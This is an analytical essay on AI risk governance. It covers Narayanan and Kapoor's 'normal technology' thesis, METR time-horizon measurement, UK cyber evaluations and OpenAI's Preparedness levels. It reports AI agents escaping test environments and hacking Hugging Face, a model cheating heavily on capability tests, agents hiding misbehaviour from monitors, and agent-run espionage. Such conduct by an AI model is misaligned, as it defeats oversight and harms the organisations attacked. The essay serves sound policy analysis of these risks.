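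They also doubt that tests of dangerous capabilities measure danger. One set of persuasion tests included checking whether a model could talk people into donating a £20 bonus to charity. People often give to charity anyway, so the result is poor evidence about whether a model could talk someone into a dangerous act.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities are likely to keep increasing indefinitely. They want to control how much power people give to capable systems, using methods from older kinds of engineering. Under the principle of least privilege, for example, a program gets only the access its task requires. A circuit breaker automatically stops a system that crosses a safety limit. Regulators introduced new circuit breakers for stock trading after the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part.

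*AI is not normal technology*, a reply to the 2025 essay, disputes that gradual impact implies continuity with past technologies. It also rejects the claim that people can keep control of AI without technical breakthroughs. A technology could indeed have a slow economic impact and still be unusually hard to control.

The sepsis tool also fits poorly with Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that a system must perform reliably in minor tasks before anyone trusts it with important ones. In their example, a robot that stole paperclips because someone had told it to fetch them quickly would be shut down and redesigned immediately. But hospitals were already using Epic's tool on patients when researchers showed how badly it performed. Adoption can be slow on average while some institutions adopt a bad system quickly, and a regulator who watches only the average will miss them.

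### The case against probabilities of catastrophe

Narayanan and Kapoor criticised probability estimates in a July 2024 essay on existential risk, and they repeat the argument in the 2025 essay. They say a probability can be based either on similar past events, as when an insurer counts accidents among similar drivers, or on a precise model, as when a poker player calculates odds from the rules of the game. They argue that an AI catastrophe has no useful set of similar past events and no precise model, so forecasters rely on personal judgments, which often differ by factors of ten or more.

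They think the rest of the cost-benefit calculation is just as uncertain. Nobody can reliably estimate the benefits that would be lost to restrictions, and restrictions might make catastrophe more likely by depriving defenders of good tools. People also value the outcomes differently. Someone who counts all the future lives that extinction would prevent may consider that loss large enough to outweigh everything else.

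The essay calls a risk speculative if we don't know whether it is really zero and further research could tell us. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled whether it was on course to do so. An estimate that nuclear war has a 10% chance of happening in the next decade is different, because it mostly reflects the unpredictability of events, which more observation is unlikely to remove. Narayanan and Kapoor class catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced system causes disaster by acting against its developer's or user's intentions, as speculative. They regard the risk of bioweapons as real, but don't think AI changes which defences work best against them.

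A speculative risk may still be large, however, and the uncertainty is a reason to measure it. Astronomers had time to measure before acting because the possible impact was seven years away. If a takeover could come within three years, as Christiano believes, there is much less time to measure.

A government that waits is also implicitly estimating p, even if it never writes down a number, because waiting makes sense only if p is below the break-even point. Narayanan and Kapoor make an estimate too, since they say their essay describes what they see as the median outcome. But the case for precaution depends on unlikely outcomes, so a reader could accept their whole account of the median and still see a 10% chance of disaster.

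A better response to unreliable numbers is to choose policies that make sense under almost any estimate, as Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend. The break-even formula shows why this works. Suppose protecting hospital computers costs 5, but protection against ordinary criminals is worth 4.9 even if AI attacks never come. A false alarm then wastes only 0.1. If early protection would prevent an extra 20 in harm from AI attacks, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of those attacks is above about 0.5%. Someone who puts that chance at 1% and someone who puts it at 50% can both support this measure, but they would disagree about one with a break-even point of 14%, and most of the argument over restrictions is about measures of that kind.

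Narayanan and Kapoor also argue against restrictions on the grounds that a liberal state shouldn't limit people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Requiring a licence to develop certain models raises this problem, while spending more on defences doesn't. They think many of the scholars who opposed California's SB 1047 did so because its justification persuaded only people who already shared its assumptions.

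Supporters of precaution can also appeal to this principle, because people outside the AI companies haven't agreed to bear the risks of a model whose own developer can't rule out catastrophic misuse, and they could reasonably reject those risks. The principle doesn't apply to the biology safeguards of 2025, which Anthropic and OpenAI imposed on themselves. It is a good argument against vague or permanent legal bans, but a weaker one against narrow limits.

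### Resilience, and how to get better evidence

Narayanan and Kapoor favor a policy of resilience, the capacity of a system to withstand harm and recover from it. They take the idea from Marchant and Stevens, who distinguish four ways of governing a new technology.

| Approach | When it mainly acts | Narayanan and Kapoor's view of it for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Risk analysis | Before harm | Poorly suited, because risks are hard to identify before deployment |
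| Precaution | Before harm | Poorly suited, for the same reason |
| Liability | After harm | Better, but causes are often uncertain and the fear of lawsuits may deter useful development |
| Resilience | After harm, with preparation beforehand | Best as the overall approach to catastrophic risks |

They group resilience policies into four categories and say that three of these will help whatever AI turns out to be. The first protects society in general, for example by supporting a free press and fair labour markets. The second builds the capacity to make good policy, through research funding, transparency requirements and more technical expertise in government. The third provides specific protections, including early-warning systems, defences against known risks and rules for reporting adverse events.

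The remaining, contentious category includes promoting competition and the release of open models, whose weights anyone can download. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that these policies would make a superintelligent system harder to control if one ever appeared. They recommend cautiously pursuing them anyway, while preparing to change course. But open release can't be reversed, so anyone who takes the possibility of superintelligence seriously has good reason to leave it until last.

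Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to make reducing uncertainty a goal in its own right, as a way to escape the evidence dilemma. Safety research concentrates on what models can do, and they say it has neglected how criminals and other attackers use models. Incident databases don't fill the gap because they draw on news reports, so they contain what journalists found newsworthy. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to fund research on these questions and to require monitoring of AI use and failures. They also propose adversarial collaborations, in which researchers who disagree design a study together.

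Governments would also tell researchers what kinds of evidence would help them decide, and would judge every AI policy partly by how it affects what people can learn. This last test doesn't always favour one side, because open models make it easier to research risks, while models that run only on a company's servers make it easier to monitor how people use them. Much of the programme overlaps with the process rules that Casper and colleagues want, although they start from the opposite worry, that there will be too little regulation.

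### Early defences and a high bar for restrictions

Narayanan and Kapoor apply their high standard of evidence to restrictions on what people may build and release. They don't say that all intervention should wait until deployment produces evidence of harm. Early-warning systems and defences have to exist before the harm they concern, and the 2025 essay also recommends auditing systems before deployment to catch catastrophic failures. Some passages can still be read as advice to do nothing until there is evidence of harm, since the essay approves of regulators' focus on the use of AI over its development and rejects methods that depend on identifying risks in advance.

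They made this clearer in May 2026, in a second essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. It answers the journalist Derek Thompson. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, had accepted much of their economic argument but thought AI's dangers abnormal enough to justify "extraordinary" government action. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such action has three marks:

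1. It restricts an activity because of harm that people anticipate, without clear evidence that the harm will occur.
2. It limits the freedom of people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose product a criminal misuses.
3. It bypasses the normal process of government, for instance through an emergency declaration or an executive order.

An intervention doesn't need all three marks to be extraordinary, but the more it has, the stronger the justification must be. The justification must also be stronger if a less restrictive alternative exists. They write that this "doesn't mean that precaution is never warranted", and describe voluntary evaluations before release as a fairly mild measure that could give defenders time to prepare. They also consider US limits on exporting advanced chips modest. They object most to licensing regimes and bans on open models.

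The marks work well as a checklist and don't always favour the developers. A capability threshold written into law, as Amodei proposes, would be precautionary but would go through a legislature. Whether it restricts an innocent party depends on the danger. A developer is at most indirectly responsible when criminals misuse its model, but it is the obvious party to restrict when its own agents break out of a test and attack another company.

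Narayanan and Kapoor's main practical objection is that restrictions on access would keep getting harsher. To the extent that nuclear controls work, it is because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. AI has no comparable bottleneck, and Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that widely available models trail the best ones by a few months at most. To stop AI capabilities from spreading, a government would have to control open models, then ordinary paid access, and perhaps eventually what researchers publish. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that the US government once restricted exports of encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing some. Courts and officials later undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

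Supporters of precaution can accept the estimate of a few months' delay and still want the restrictions. Developers took months to build the biology filters, and hospitals would need months to fix their computers. The delay may be long enough for this work, even if it can't keep a capability secret forever. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that restricting access might help in the short run, so the dispute is partly about whether anyone would use the time well. The May essay is pessimistic about this, because resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation between agencies, and the US government is bad at all of these.

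### Attackers and adoption figures

The May essay also separates two arguments that readers had often confused. Slow adoption explains why AI will change the labour market gradually, but it doesn't protect anyone from misuse, because an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". The risk of misuse depends instead on the offence-defence balance, meaning whether a new capability helps attackers more than defenders.

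This limits the use of adoption figures as a trigger for government action. The 2025 essay calls the adoption rate of new applications a key metric to track, because regulators might be unable to step in if adoption became too fast. That makes sense for accidents, which become more frequent as more firms give agents access to payments or patient records. But if a government planned to act once 20% of firms used autonomous agents, five criminals with one good agent could attack thousands of firms that have never used AI while hardly changing that figure. A trigger for misuse has to rely on other signals, such as tests of what attackers could do with a model, measurements of how quickly defenders repair their systems, or early attacks and near misses.

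Narayanan and Kapoor expect the balance to favour defenders if governments invest in defence. Their best example is the fuzzer, a program that feeds software huge numbers of unusual inputs to find flaws. Fuzzers have long done this at a scale no human could match. Anyone can download them, but defenders benefited because they had better access to their own systems and could test them first. Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that a biological attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, so governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials. Most novices in Hong and colleagues' trial failed to complete the laboratory work, which gives this some support.

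Slow adoption is also a problem for resilience, however, because defences have to spread through organisations too. A hospital needs a budget, staff and permission to interrupt its systems before it can install better security, while a criminal gang needs only an AI subscription. If diffusion is as slow as Narayanan and Kapoor say, defenders may be slow to benefit from AI even when it helps them more in principle. The May essay accepts that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk, and that the transition won't be smooth by default. The slow spread of defences is the best reason to limit access for a time and give defenders a head start, and it follows from the normal-technology account itself.

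### What Kapoor and Narayanan changed in September 2026

By September, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped the limits of their developers' tests, and in the best-known case OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Researchers who worry about takeover mostly saw a failure of alignment, meaning that the agents were pursuing the wrong aims, while security professionals mostly saw companies neglecting ordinary precautions. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) look for a middle position. They treat the breaches as primarily a security problem but say nobody has yet worked out how to control agents as their capabilities grow.

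They admit that in 2025 they paid too little attention to risks that arise while developers are still building and testing a model. This is a substantial change, because their restatement of the thesis a year earlier had placed AI's harms at deployment. A model in testing has no adoption figures, since nobody outside the company uses it, so advocates of precaution can reply that a trigger based on deployment will always come too late for this kind of harm. Developers would need to meet security requirements before they run a capable agent at all, and capability tests are one of the few signals available by then. The tests themselves also have to be secure, since the agents attacked Hugging Face during one.

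Kapoor and Narayanan also say that they underplayed jaggedness, the tendency of AI to be much better at some tasks than at others that people find similarly difficult. This led them to underestimate how quickly capabilities could improve in areas such as cybersecurity. Someone who favours precaution will ask why biology or another field couldn't surprise them in the same way, and will want wider safety margins everywhere. Kapoor and Narayanan answer that cyberattacks have unusual properties that let agents carry them out without people. That is plausible, since an agent can write and run an attack on a computer but can't grow a virus there. But it would be more reassuring if they had predicted cybersecurity's special danger instead of explaining it afterwards.

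Their most damaging admission is that they were too confident companies would take basic precautions. The 2025 essay had expected market forces, supported by regulation, to make companies control their AI, because poorly controlled AI would make too many errors to be good business. In ChinaTalk's *Cyber Apocalypse, Now?*, Joshua Saxe, who until recently led AI security work at Meta, says that OpenAI's models had broken out twice before they reached Hugging Face. OpenAI noticed and thought it had fixed the problem. Saxe adds that several other organisations, including Anthropic and Meta, had had similar incidents within about a year, so the industry knew of the danger and still didn't take basic measures.

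Advocates of precaution conclude from this that society can't count on companies to respond to warnings voluntarily, so some safeguards should be binding before a model runs. The same facts support milder remedies. Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, blames the incidents on faulty test environments that years-old security standards could have prevented, and suggests that Congress could require companies to report such incidents. Kapoor and Narayanan want the law to make clear that companies are liable for what their agents do, and want standards for how AI companies govern themselves. These demands on developers are firmer than most of those in the 2025 essay, and they don't depend on estimating the probability of a takeover. A rule that a company must repair its test environment before continuing might fix careless security, which a pause alone wouldn't do.

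They think their continuity hypothesis has held up best of their claims. Agents misbehaved in public view while they were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done, and the public reacted fiercely. On this account, small failures provide a warning before large ones become possible. OpenAI's decisions in September to pause training and hold back a model are good evidence for part of this, because a company bore large costs after fairly small harm.

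But the observation is weak evidence that no agent can hide its misbehaviour, because people mostly learn about the agents that hide it badly. Suppose clumsy incidents like these are 95% likely if no agent can hide its misbehaviour and 80% likely if a few can. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.2, which would raise someone's confidence that none can from 50% to 54%. Better evidence would come from planting hidden misbehaviour and checking how often the company's monitoring finds it.

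The hypothesis also doesn't specify how much time the warning gives. OpenAI had warnings from the earlier escapes, but the larger breach still happened. The public learned of Google's breaches four months after they happened. Precaution is less urgent if small failures precede large ones by five years than by five months, and we can't infer which to expect from the history of electricity.

On cybersecurity, Kapoor and Narayanan no longer ask for certainty before acting. They say agents might soon make widespread attacks possible, and that this justifies urgent action even though nobody can yet be sure the balance will shift towards attackers. They mostly want to respond to this early signal with stronger defences and better control of agents, whereas Amodei and Christiano also want to slow development.

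An episode five weeks later tested how fast defenders could move. According to *The Hackening* (2026), a post on AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, researchers using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol found two critical flaws in PHP, the programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites. Another team independently found the same problem in one night, using a basic prompt that asked a leading model to find serious vulnerabilities. Defenders planned to release a fix before announcing the details, but news of the flaws got out more than six hours early. Amazon reported that attackers had exploited the problem as early as 17 October, four days before disclosure.

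The attackers may not have used AI, and the damage was much smaller than it could have been. Defenders with AI found the flaws and had a repair almost ready, which is how Kapoor and Narayanan hope the balance between attackers and defenders will work. But a repair protects only the sites whose owners install it, and the attackers had a four-day start.

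## METR's time horizon and the disputed step from tests to the world

People who want months of warning about dangerous agents have to look at trends in test results, and the trend they cite most often is in METR's time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) proposed the measure because benchmark scores had no clear real-world meaning. A task's length is easier to interpret than a score of 70% on a coding benchmark, because most people have some idea of what a programmer gets done in an afternoon.

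### How METR builds the measure

METR's current suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained and has a result that a program can check. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to do the tasks as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which limits the influence of one very slow person. When it has no reliable times, it mostly uses expert estimates. An agent tries each task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated.

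Agents succeed less often on longer tasks. METR assumes that the success rate p follows a logistic curve,

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the time a human needs. METR picks the values of h and β that best fit each model's results. When t equals h, the success rate is 50%, so h is the 50% horizon. The other number, β, measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 80% and solving for t gives the 80% horizon:

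t = h × (1/4)^(1/β).

For Claude Opus 4.6, METR's March 2026 figures put the 50% horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes and the 80% horizon at about 70 minutes, which makes β about 0.6. On this curve, the model finishes about two-thirds of four-hour tasks and 40% of 24-hour tasks. Two people who quote horizons of 12 hours and 70 minutes may therefore be describing the same model.

METR plots the time horizons of successive leading models against their release dates and fits a trend line that assumes a constant doubling time. The estimated doubling time depends on the starting year. In its January 2026 update, METR found 196 days for the period since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. In the same update, the 50% horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released nine months later.

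A time horizon describes how hard a task is, though readers often take it to be how long an agent can work alone. One of the measure's main designers corrected this misreading in METR's January note on the measure's limitations. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The people in the comparison are professionals who start each task without knowing the project, so they are closer to new hires than to experienced members of the team.

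### From 16 hours to 160

A government might plan to require stronger safeguards once a model reaches a 50% horizon of 160 hours, about four working weeks. On 8 May 2026, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a horizon of at least 16 hours. If that horizon is exactly 16 hours, reaching the threshold would take a tenfold increase, or about 3.32 doublings (log₂10).

| Doubling time | Period that METR fitted | Days to grow tenfold | Date of a 160-hour horizon |
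|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | Since 2024 | 296 | 28 February 2027 |
| 131 days | Since 2023 | 435 | 17 July 2027 |
| 196 days | Since 2019 | 651 | 18 February 2028 |

The trigger date differs by almost a year between the fastest and slowest trends. If the safeguards take six months to build, work has to begin in August 2026 on the fastest trend and in August 2027 on the slowest. A government that planned for the slowest trend and got the fastest would start building nearly six months after the model had passed the trigger.

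So far, people who predicted slow growth in the time horizon have been wrong. The 2025 paper gave OpenAI's o3 a horizon of around 110 minutes and a doubling time of about seven months. At that rate, the horizon would have reached 16 hours in February 2027, but it did so nine months earlier. Cotra (2026) describes a similar miss in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In January she guessed that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would exceed about 40. By early March, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February, was about 12 hours, and she concluded that her forecast was much too low.

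METR published a new estimate on 20 November in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Faisal (2026), *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and horizons double roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, horizons would reach the 160-hour trigger in May 2027. The new suite includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, so its values aren't strictly comparable with the 16-hour estimate from May. But a 40-hour horizon for a model released in early September matches the 89-day trend, while the 196-day trend predicts only 24 hours. A government choosing today would do better to plan for the faster dates.

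### How firm the numbers are

The May figure was at the edge of what METR could measure. Of the 228 tasks, 31 take eight hours or more, five take 16 or more, and none takes longer than 30. METR had human completion times for only five of the 31. It therefore calls any value above 16 hours unreliable. Cotra gives the 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours.

Horizon estimates also depend on the statistical method. On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, where a penalty term had made every curve slightly too flat. A flatter curve stays above 50% for longer, so the mistake had inflated the horizons of strong models. The correction lowered recent horizons by up to 20%.

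Another odd result of flat curves is that a better record can lower an agent's 50% horizon. Agents sometimes fail tasks that take people a few minutes, and the logistic curve can fit those failures only by flattening. When METR's analyst counted Claude Opus 4.6 as having passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled.

The choice of tasks also makes a large difference. Without the tasks that METR has made public, Opus 4.6's time horizon falls by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a few machine-learning tasks on which it did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. The human times are also noisy, since one professional's time is often two or three times longer or shorter than is typical. Correcting for this might lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, although METR can't rule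 out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60%.

Most of these adjustments lower the 50% horizon, so METR's published values from early 2026 are probably somewhat too high. These errors only modestly affect estimates of when a trigger will be reached. A 20% reduction is about a third of a doubling, which delays the date by one to two months. A 40% reduction delays it by two to five months. The choice between the 2019 and 2024 trends affects the date more than either reduction.

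A model that cheats causes more trouble. In June, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same standard agent software. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR normally counts a run as a failure if the model breaks the rules or exploits a loophole. R&D World gives the results under three scoring rules:

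| How METR scored the cheating runs | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| As failures (METR's usual rule) | About 11.3 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours (interval from 13 to 11,400 hours) |
| As successes | Over 270 hours |

The upper end of that interval is more than five years of full-time work. The estimate is so imprecise because excluding the runs removed the data for several of the longest tasks. METR did not consider any of the three values a robust measurement.

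If the trigger were set at 160 hours, the scoring rule alone would decide whether OpenAI had to act, so a law that uses time horizons has to specify the rule. The usual rule is sensible for judging how much honest work a model can do. It may understate danger, because a criminal doesn't care whether an agent reached its goal in the approved way. But a trick that works only against METR's scoring program isn't evidence that the model could do the task. METR also notes that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post before publication, a condition that would be hard to accept for a test that triggers a legal duty.

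### Reliability, and work inside the companies

An employer usually needs more than a 50% success rate. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, a GPT-5 agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and gave mixed results on the rest. A manager who knew in advance which tasks the agent would always complete could delegate those without checking the results, but otherwise someone has to check all of its work.

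*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), by Rabanser, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, measures reliability separately from capability and divides it into consistency (whether repeated runs agree), robustness to small changes in conditions, predictability of failure, and safety (how bad the failures are). The researchers tested successive models and found that large gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

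METR's 80% and 50% horizons have grown at about the same rate, which seems to contradict this but is weaker evidence about reliability than it looks. METR says in its note on limitations that the two aren't fully independent. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so better results on very long tasks can flatten it and lower the 80% horizon even if the agent is no worse at short ones.

Data from inside a company are more informative here. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often agents completed its researchers' own tasks in March and October. One can roughly fit METR's curve to those results by assuming that every task in a group has the group's middle length (2.8 hours and 5.7 hours).

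| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| 50% horizon, from the fitted curve | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% horizon, from the fitted curve | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

On this calculation, the 50% horizon for real research work doubled about every five months, a little slower than METR's trend, while the 80% horizon hardly changed. The 80% values are rough because they lie well outside the range of the data, and researchers may have given agents harder work as the agents improved. Even so, the difference between the two trends explains how people can disagree about whether the same company's agents are advancing quickly.

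Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, also finds an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes for OpenAI, and nine minutes for Google. He says that forecasts based on METR's chart are 33 times too high for OpenAI and 41 times too high for Google. Part of this gap comes from whose working time is used to measure task length. Naam notes that an expert might do METR's tasks up to ten times faster than the people METR timed, and a full tenfold difference would shrink the OpenAI gap from 33 times to about 3. He also compares the companies' data with horizons he infers from a general index of AI ability, not with METR's own measurements. His claim that the charts are wrong is too strong, but he is right that nobody should read a benchmark horizon as the length of job an agent can take over at work.

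An agent's success depends at least as much on the kind of work as on its length. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running finished models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a trial of six models on tasks from the work of staff at Epoch AI, a research organisation. None met the standard expected of an employee, even though two of them had the highest scores on Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

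METR's November update found the same weakness. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on millions of problems with checkable answers, but training one to choose a good research question is much harder. Kapoor welcomed the new tests and said the result did not surprise him.

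METR has also tried to measure the effect of AI on a whole company. Its staff worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports their estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. They attributed around 80% of the speed-up to AI. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees had said the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

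METR warned that the twice-as-fast estimate could be too high because it relies on tasks that are easy to check. Economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whose analysis Naam cites, think higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. Outsiders can't settle the matter because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

### What happens to the extra code

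Studies of software developers also examine what companies do with the code that AI agents write. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), by He and colleagues, tracked one company before and after it gave its developers a "2x mandate". The number of pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before accepting, rose to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, and AI came to write about 90% of them.

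The number of developers reviewing changes grew only 1.5 times, so each had about twice the load. The share of changes reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI system rose from about 19% to 84%. After the mandate, changes written by AI were about 56% larger than others by the same author and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to acceptance. The company eventually began approving some changes automatically.

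Together, the shares and the growth in volume mean that the number of changes no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold, from 11 to 99 for every 100 changes the company used to make. AI-written changes were accepted as often as others, which is mildly reassuring, but a company that checks less will also accept more bad changes. The study covers only one company, and without a comparison group we can't be sure how much of the growth came from AI and how much from the mandate.

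Across many projects, the gains from AI shrink as the work gets closer to users. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that organisations adapt slowly. It also suggests that a long time horizon is poor evidence of large near-term economic effects.

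### Why weak output is poor evidence of weak attacks

It would be a mistake to conclude that the same agents can do little harm. An agent that succeeds 5% of the time is nearly useless as an employee, because someone has to find and repair the other 95% of its work. But suppose a criminal sends it against 60 similar companies, and each attack has an independent 5% chance of success. The chance of at least one break-in is

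1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%.

A company, by contrast, often needs every step of a project to go right. If a project has 20 such steps, an agent that gets each one right 95% of the time will finish the project without help only 36% of the time.

Attackers also avoid the bottleneck that He and colleagues describe. Nobody needs to review an attack for quality or maintain it for ten years, and the attacker can usually see at once whether it worked. In this respect, a break-in is more like the checkable tasks on which models do best than like ordinary office work. The low success rates inside OpenAI and Google are therefore a poor guide to what agents can do for criminals.

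Repeated attempts help less when they aren't independent. An agent with a 50% success rate would succeed at least once in five independent tries 97% of the time. But GPT-5 failed every time on about a third of the tasks near its horizon, so repetition would not have raised the share of those tasks it solved above about 67%. This may stop an attacker with a single target, such as one particular bank, but an attacker who will accept any victim can move on to a company that the agent can break into.

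Defenders can also limit the number of attempts. Suppose each attack has a 5% chance of succeeding and a 10% chance of getting the attacker caught and stopped. The attacker then has at most a one-in-three chance (5/15) of succeeding before being stopped, however many targets there are. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's case for better defences, since detection lowers the risk without any change in the models.

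These arguments apply to some dangers more than others. In the laboratory trial of novices, one attempt at a task could take days or weeks and use up materials, so patience and money limit how often a biological attacker can try. If the danger is that AI will speed up AI research beyond anyone's control, the productivity of the companies' own researchers is what matters, so the weak 80% horizon at OpenAI is some reassurance. Attempts are cheapest and success is easiest to check in cyberattacks. A trigger for them should count how many of a large set of realistic targets an agent can break into, and at what cost, because a 50% or 80% horizon can stay below a threshold while the agent succeeds often enough to be dangerous.

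## Cyber tests and the first attacks carried out with agents

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body, has tested the hacking skills of AI models since 2023. In its basic tests, a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a small, self-contained system. AISI timed human experts on over a third of these tasks and uses experts' estimates for the rest. It then calculates the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, much as METR does for software work.

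In November 2025 AISI estimated that this cyber horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026). Doubling every 8 months multiplies the horizon by 2.8 each year, while doubling every 4.7 months multiplies it by 5.9.

Even the faster estimate was too slow for the next models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in late September 2025, had a horizon of 16 minutes. Growing from there to eight hours would have taken about 39 months on the November estimate and 23 on the February one. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced about six months after Sonnet 4.5, completed all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt.

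Six tasks is a small sample, and AISI has few human timings for them. The longest task takes 12 hours, so AISI can't tell how much longer a task the newest models could complete. AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes. Without that limit, the models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon.

AISI's harder tests are cyber ranges, simulated company networks that a model starts inside and has to take over. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

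A month later, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to show that the newer version is better than the April one, because two equally good versions would differ by at least this much more than a third of the time. The results on AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, are better evidence of improvement. The April version never finished it, and the newer one finished it in 3 of 10 attempts. A model can improve without a change of name, so a single test before release can be out of date within weeks.

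### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

AISI's results don't oblige anyone to act, whereas OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a policy first published in 2023, links safeguards to levels of capability. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026 (on the 5th, according to Blockchain News' *OpenAI Achieves High Cybersecurity Rating and Launches $10 Million API Credit Initiative*). It launched the model alongside a trusted access pilot and $10 million in credits, both for cybersecurity work. OpenAI says it has strengthened its cyber safeguards with every launch since.

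A model reaches the next level, Critical, if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them. It also reaches this level if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on well-protected targets given only a broad goal. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level for Astra, a model it had not yet released. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and began monitoring the model wherever it acted as an agent.

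OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. When the monitoring system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff, who have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. This procedure applies the "cannot rule out" standard to one running agent instead of a whole model.

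OpenAI also paused some training of its latest models for two weeks that summer. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) dates the pause to the aftermath of the Hugging Face breach, so an incident set off at least part of the August slowdown, although people often attribute the pause to the Astra tests. The test result more clearly affected the controls on Astra itself.

On 1 September OpenAI declared that Astra had reached Critical. Its staff had tested the model on 20 recently disclosed browser flaws because they feared that an older benchmark had leaked into its training data. During that test Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and gained full control of a well-protected operating system. OpenAI first limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers and planned to widen access for defenders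 later. It had put its stricter controls in place 25 days before it was sure that Astra had reached Critical, because it could not rule this out.

### The espionage campaign of September 2025

Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September 2025 and spent ten days tracing it, banning accounts as it found them. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), which Anthropic published on 13 November, attributes the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and succeeded in a few cases.

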